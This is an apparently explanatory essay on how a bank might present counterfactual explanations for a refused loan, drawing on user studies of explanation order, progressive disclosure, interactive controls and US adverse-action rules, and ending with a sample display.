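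An applicant can understand a cap such as "we never suggest more than three changes", and a regulator can check it, whereas "we set $\gamma$ to 1.2" means nothing without the units of effort. The feasibility filter also has better support than any weight on length, because AWP's participants rejected plans that exceeded their limits. And the bank needs to compare efforts only among a few short candidates, so it never has to decide how many hours of work are equivalent to one extra change.

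The cap on the number of changes would still be a judgment. Kanamori and colleagues allowed at most four changes in their main experiments, partly because longer plans take more computation, but they didn't test that limit on readers. A cap of three would stay within the range in which Liedeker and colleagues found counterfactuals about equally understandable, though that doesn't show that four would be too many.

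The bank could choose the cap to suit itself, as it could with any rule, by setting it at one to show A or at six to show C. It should therefore have to announce the cap in advance.

A cap also makes a small difference in length decisive. With a limit of three changes, the bank would reject a plan with four trivial changes in favor of one that takes a year of saving. A weight handles such cases better if it is roughly right.

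A very low cap may also leave some applicants without an explanation. When Tan and colleagues allowed their system to change only one feature, it could explain between 63 and 95 percent of recommendations, depending on the dataset, compared with between 86 and 100 percent when there was no limit. Amgoud and Cooper warn that removing changes people can't make may have the same effect. If no candidate meets both the cap and the feasibility limits, the bank could raise the cap by one, since a feasible plan with four changes is more useful than no plan. It shouldn't relax the feasibility limits, because a shorter plan doesn't help an applicant who can't carry it out.

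## What should the interface show first, and what should follow?

After ranking B first (less card debt and a smaller loan), the bank still has to decide what to show beside it and how much of the display the applicant can change. Researchers have tested several of these choices, but mostly in tasks quite unlike a loan refusal.

Order clearly matters if the applicant never gets to the second candidate. In the course-planning experiment by Upadhyay and colleagues, most people who saw a single counterfactual followed it, even when the timetable made it slow. Order could also affect people who read everything, because they may give more weight to early information (the primacy effect) or judge what comes later by comparison with what came first (anchoring). For example, paying off $2,500 of card debt, as B suggests, might seem fairly easy to someone who has just read about A's $23,000 raise,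 a comparison that isn't available to someone who reads B first.

### Do first impressions last?

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, tested whether people's first experiences with an AI affect how they use it later. Students used an AI to search 30 cooking videos and find out whether kitchen staff were following nine rules, such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". The AI recognized some actions and objects reliably and others badly. Everyone received the same rules, but one group started with those that showed the AI at its best, and the other started with those that exposed its mistakes.

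Among the 110 students in the analysis, those who saw the AI's strengths first gave more wrong answers ($p < 0.05$), apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first later underestimated how well it recognized the things it was good at. The order accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in wrong answers. Half of the students also saw explanations of the AI's output, but these had no detectable effect on errors.

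The researchers controlled the order by rearranging the list, because people in pilot tests had worked through it from top to bottom. A bank's applicants will probably work through a list the same way.

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, found much weaker effects in two experiments with 713 people. A fictitious AI drew a box around the face in a blurred photograph, and participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the AI placed 60 percent of its boxes correctly overall for every participant. Halfway through, its accuracy rose from 40 to 80 percent for some people, fell from 80 to 40 percent for others, and stayed at 60 percent for the rest.

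The three groups gave almost identical ratings of the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness, from 3.06 to 3.13 out of 7 ($p = 0.909$). Order had a clear effect only on difficult photographs with a misplaced box. For these photographs, people who had seen most of the AI's mistakes early ended up with boxes that overlapped with the AI's by 19 percent on average, compared with 24 percent in the other groups. In the second experiment, participants believed that the AI had been updated between two sessions. Its accuracy in the first session had no detectable effect on how much they agreed with it or how they rated it in the second session.

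The two studies may disagree because their tasks differed. In one, participants could usually see for themselves whether a box was around a face, so they had little need for a general impression of the AI. In the other, the students with the cooking videos had to decide which search results were worth checking. Loan applicants are more like the students, because they can't tell whether B would work until they apply again.

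However, both studies varied when people saw an AI's successes and failures over many cases, not the order of several explanations for one decision, so they can't show whether reading one explanation first changes how people react to the next. A bank could test this by showing the same two explanations in both orders. Until then, the best reason to choose the first explanation carefully is that many applicants may not read any further.

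### A simple version first

If many applicants stop early, the bank could start with a brief explanation and offer the rest on request. Designers call this progressive disclosure. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, arrived at the idea through two studies of the E-meter, a web page that estimated how positive or negative a person's writing was.

In the first study, 100 people tried two versions of the E-meter. One showed a single gauge for the whole text, which filled up and turned green as the writing became more positive. The other also colored each word according to its effect on the estimate. People expected the more detailed version to perform better, but no longer thought so after using it. Their comments suggest that the colored words distracted them and undermined the rules of thumb they had formed about how the system worked.

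The colors also gave people more chances to notice the model's mistakes, and its estimates were off by about 16 points out of 100 on average. After the second study, Springer and Whittaker concluded that people may benefit from simplified feedback at first, partly because it hides possible errors while they learn how the system works.

The first study compared two fixed displays, so it can't show that progressive disclosure works better than showing all the details at once. A loan letter also shouldn't aim to hide errors. If the bank has recorded the wrong card debt, the applicant needs to find out quickly. B helps because "$1,500 instead of $4,000" includes the recorded figure, but B doesn't show what the bank recorded about savings or employment. An applicant should be able to see the whole record with one click.

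The approach works only if people who need the details ask for them. Springer and Whittaker describe earlier research suggesting that people give an explanation little thought while a system does what they expect, and examine it more carefully when the system surprises them. An applicant who expected to be refused a loan may therefore be less likely to click for the details than one who expected to get it, even though both could need the advice equally.

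### One counterfactual or several at once

Designers who use progressive disclosure still have to decide how many counterfactuals to put on the first screen. In *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023) compared showing several counterfactuals with showing one, using a loan application. They worried that several might be too much information for people who knew little about lending or machine learning, so their interface included features for comparing the counterfactuals. People who saw several scored higher on an objective test of how well they understood the system, and were more satisfied.

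Several counterfactuals contain more information than one, so the better test results don't necessarily mean that the display was easier to read. But the bank has the extra information and can choose to show it. The result fits the course-planning experiment, in which people who saw two counterfactuals side by side usually found the one that suited the timetable, when either of them did. Neither study tested showing one counterfactual first and the others after a click.

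A display can include several counterfactuals and still be short. A and B together contain three changes, half as many as C alone. Placing A below B would also show the applicant that income mattered to the decision, which they might doubt if they saw only B. Few applicants could get the 60 percent raise in A, so A would serve mainly as an explanation and B as the plan.

That is a good reason to put both on the first screen. Adding C would raise the number of changes from three to nine, and most of what it adds is useful only to someone who has already rejected B.

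### Giving the reader control

Another option is to let applicants adjust the explanations themselves. They know which changes they can make, so an adjustable display could save them from reading explanations they would never use. However, they would have to learn how to use it.

*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 64 students of technical subjects in Karlsruhe. Each student had 30 minutes to work out how a model used five features, labeled only A to E (unrelated to the loan candidates), to predict an outcome. The students could choose from ten cases and generate ten counterfactuals at a time, as often as they liked.

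The program had three versions, each with settings that made a feature more or less likely to change. The settings were fixed in one version and random in another. In the third, students adjusted them with sliders, which they could also use to exclude features. Everyone could generate unlimited counterfactuals, which was meant to make the information equivalent across versions. Many earlier comparisons had given people more information in the interactive version, which makes it hard to tell whether control itself helped.

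| | Fixed | Set at random | Set by the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Understanding, test score out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Understanding, self-rated out of 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

Students with sliders found the task more mentally demanding than students with fixed settings did, and felt they understood the model less. They also found the task more frustrating than either of the other groups did, and did not score detectably better on the test. They excluded about a third of the available features, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to make the task manageable.

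The study had only 21 or 22 students per group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The results are compatible with control raising the test score by about half a point out of ten.

The sliders themselves may have caused some of the frustration. According to one part of the paper, moving a slider down makes a feature *more* likely to change, until the lowest position excludes it. The technical description implies the opposite. If the first description is right, the sliders were confusing, and better ones might have been less of a burden.

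The task also gave students no personal reason to exclude anything, because a feature called "D" can't be too expensive or take too long to change. A loan applicant who says "I can't borrow less than $14,000" is telling the bank something it doesn't know, rather than experimenting to learn how the model works, and they only have to say it once.

*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this kind of input. Participants fed leaves from five plants to an alien and had to find a healthy diet within a budget. Before each attempt, they set limits on the leaves of each plant. If the attempt failed, one group got no help, while two other groups could press a button for a counterfactual. Each of these two groups had a different algorithm generating the counterfactuals.

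Among the 70 people in the analysis, both groups shown counterfactuals found better diets than the group without them and were better at identifying which plants mattered. But how much people said they trusted the system's predictions did not differ detectably between the three groups ($p = 0.951$).

This doesn't show that asking for limits helped. Kölmel and colleagues describe the experiment as comparing counterfactuals with and without user feedback, but people in both counterfactual groups set limits. Unlike them, the group without help got no counterfactuals.

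People who used UFCE, an algorithm developed by Suffian and colleagues, found better diets than people who used DiCE, an existing algorithm ($p = 0.022$). They also felt more confident in the suggestions ($p = 0.04$) and safer relying on them ($p = 0.009$), although when asked directly, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the suggestions ($p = 0.796$). UFCE searches for counterfactuals that change one, two or three features, and the experiment used whichever was nearest to the participant's input. DiCE has no such limit and is designed to produce varied suggestions. Shorter suggestions may have contributed to UFCE's success, but the algorithms differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't test the effect of length separately.

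### Questions instead of sliders

The bank could also ask applicants a few questions and adjust the candidate explanations for them. In *Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with free exploration. Twelve students each played two fictional people who had been refused loans, using a different interface for each.

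The guided interface showed one plan. The student rated it from "Terrible" to "Great", then rated how difficult each change would be and could set acceptable limits. They could accept the plan or ask for another that took these answers into account. The exploratory interface showed one or more plans and let the student set limits on any of 31 features, but it didn't learn from their choices.

The researchers modeled the exploratory interface on GAM Coach (2023), a program by Wang and colleagues that lets people build a plan by adjusting the features themselves. According to Esfahani and colleagues, people who tested GAM Coach liked asking "what if" questions but needed several attempts to learn how it worked. Some of its plans also seemed to go against common sense, which confused them.

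The students' ratings of the two interfaces did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising with only 12 people. One student preferred the guided interface because the other "took too much time and confused me", while another found the exploratory one more exciting because it gave her more control. Students valued the freedom to change things, but none made elaborate use of it. If real applicants are similar, the bank could put detailed controls behind a link without losing much.

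Esfahani and colleagues also report that students who spent longer with the guided interface rated it higher, while those who spent longer with the exploratory one rated it lower. The evidence for this is poor. One reported correlation is 2.6, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1, and most of the others are small enough to be due to chance.

The evidence for asking people what they can do is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of asking. In the interviews behind the AWP ranking rule, people usually chose the plan that fitted the preferences they had expressed earlier. But those interviews took about two hours per person, and a bank can probably ask only one or two questions. The most useful question is probably which of the changes shown the applicant can't make, because the answer can immediately rule out a candidate explanation.

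### Making a long counterfactual easier to read

Sometimes a long counterfactual will be the only one left, and the bank can't shorten it without making it false. The bank can still make it easier to read. Number lines, for example, were quicker to use than sentences in the study by VanNostrand and colleagues. The bank could also group C's changes under headings such as "the loan" and "your finances", though none of the studies discussed here tested such grouping with counterfactuals.

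Another method is to mark the most important changes. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing textual counterfactual explanation intelligibility through Counterfactual Feature Importance*, developed it for text, where changing a classifier's decision can require changing many words. They score each changed word either by the classifier's gradient, which measures how strongly its output responds to small changes, or by how much closer the change brought the search to its goal. A display can then emphasize the highest-scoring words. In the abstract, they present this as a way to make long counterfactuals easier to understand, but they mention no test with readers.

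The same could be done with C. In the invented points system from earlier, the application was 23 points short, and C's changes to card debt, loan amount and income supply 8.3 points. Suppose the other three changes supply the rest as follows:

| Change in C | Points |
|---|---|
| Term 42 months instead of 36 | 8.0 |
| Open credit lines four instead of five | 5.0 |
| Card debt $3,400 instead of $4,000 | 3.6 |
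| Loan $14,000 instead of $15,000 | 3.2 |
| Savings $1,800 instead of $1,500 | 1.7 |
| Income $39,500 instead of $38,000 | 1.5 |
| Total | 23.0 |

Emphasizing the first two rows would help a reader who wants to understand the decision, because more than half of the points come from those rows. But an applicant who wants a plan might think the other changes are optional. If they made only the two emphasized changes, they would gain 13 points and the bank would refuse them again. Even if they skipped only the small rise in income, they would be 1.5 points short.

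So if the interface marks how important each change is, it should also say plainly that all six are necessary. Check boxes might suit a plan better, since an empty box shows that something remains to be done. A bank that wants to use either should test whether people can say afterward what they would have to do, not only whether they like the page.

### The limit of four reasons in US credit law

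US lenders already have a guideline for how long one kind of explanation should be. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone consumer credit must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the act, doesn't set a number of reasons, but according to its official commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

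A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender has used a credit score. The lender must then disclose the key factors that lowered the score, in order of their importance. There can be up to four, plus the number of recent credit inquiries if that was also a key factor. (Regulators can revise these rules, so a bank should check the wording in force before designing a letter.)

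These lists contain reasons for a refusal, not counterfactuals. "Amount of card debt" is a factor that counted against the applicant, but it doesn't show what amount would have been low enough. B gives an amount that would have been low enough if the loan had also been smaller, but it leaves out income, even if income was the main reason for the refusal. So the bank can't replace the required reasons with B.

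The difference also affects what the bank can leave out. It can drop D from its list of plans, but Regulation B's commentary doesn't allow a lender to omit any of the main reasons for a refusal. If age was one of them, the list of reasons has to include it.

For the same reason, the guideline doesn't imply a limit of four *changes*. Some of C's six changes contribute very little, so not all of them are main reasons. The figure of four also comes from a regulator's advice, not from experiments with counterfactuals.

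The order of the list could still be useful. Applicants can use reasons ranked by importance to see what mattered most, and plans ranked by effort to decide where to start. Showing both might encourage them to consider their own circumstances. People with ranked lists did so more often in the course-planning experiment, but that experiment didn't test showing both kinds of list together.

### A display for the refused loan

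The first screen for our applicant could begin like this:

> We did not approve your application for $15,000. We would have approved it if your card debt had been $1,500 instead of $4,000 and you had asked for $12,500. We would also have approved it if your income had been $61,000 instead of $38,000. Each option assumes that the rest of your application stays the same.

This message is 59 words long, only eight more than C written as a single sentence. Its final sentence is meant to stop the applicant from following B and then accepting a lower-paid job. Below the message, the screen lists the main reasons for the refusal in order of importance.

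Three links follow, and each opens with one click. "Show other ways" reveals a comparison with C:

| | Your application | Option 1 (B) | Option 2 (A) | Option 3 (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card debt | $4,000 | $1,500 | – | $3,400 |
| Loan | $15,000 | $12,500 | – | $14,000 |
| Income | $38,000 | – | $61,000 | $39,500 |
| Term | 36 months | – | – | 42 months |
| Savings | $1,500 | – | – | $1,800 |
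| Open credit lines | 5 | – | – | 4 |

"I can't make one of these changes" lets the applicant say which one, and what they could manage instead. "Check this decision" shows everything the bank recorded about the applicant and how to contest the refusal. It also includes D, because an applicant who suspects age discrimination shouldn't have to guess that D exists.

The evidence for these choices varies a good deal:

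| Choice | Tested or inferred | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More than one counterfactual on the first screen | Tested | Bove and colleagues found better understanding and satisfaction with several than with one |
| B above A | Inferred | People tend to start at the top, but no study here varied the order of counterfactuals |
| C behind a click | Inferred | Springer and Whittaker recommend simple feedback first, but their first study compared fixed displays |
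| A question about what the applicant can't do | Partly tested | People's stated preferences predicted their choices in long interviews, but a single question is untested |
| No sliders on the first screen | Tested in another task | Kölmel and colleagues found more frustration and no detectable gain in understanding |
| A warning that everything else must stay the same | Inferred | It addresses a likely mistake, but may not prevent it |
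| Reasons listed beside the counterfactuals | Inferred | The law requires reasons, but their effect in combination with counterfactuals is untested |

C should come first when the applicant's answers rule out both shorter options. Suppose they need at least $14,000 to buy a car and can't get a raise of more than 5 percent. B offers too small a loan and A requires far too large a raise, but C fits both limits. The screen should then replace B with C and show it as a list, with a note that all six changes are necessary. Keeping B at the top because it is shorter would make the applicant read a plan they have already rejected. Putting C first is also an inference, though the interviews behind AWP support taking the applicant's limits into account.

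The interface could also show a longer counterfactual first to applicants who find the short one too trivial to believe. But the bank can't know in advance who they are, and the list of reasons may already satisfy them. Letting them open the comparison themselves would make more sense than giving everyone a longer first screen.
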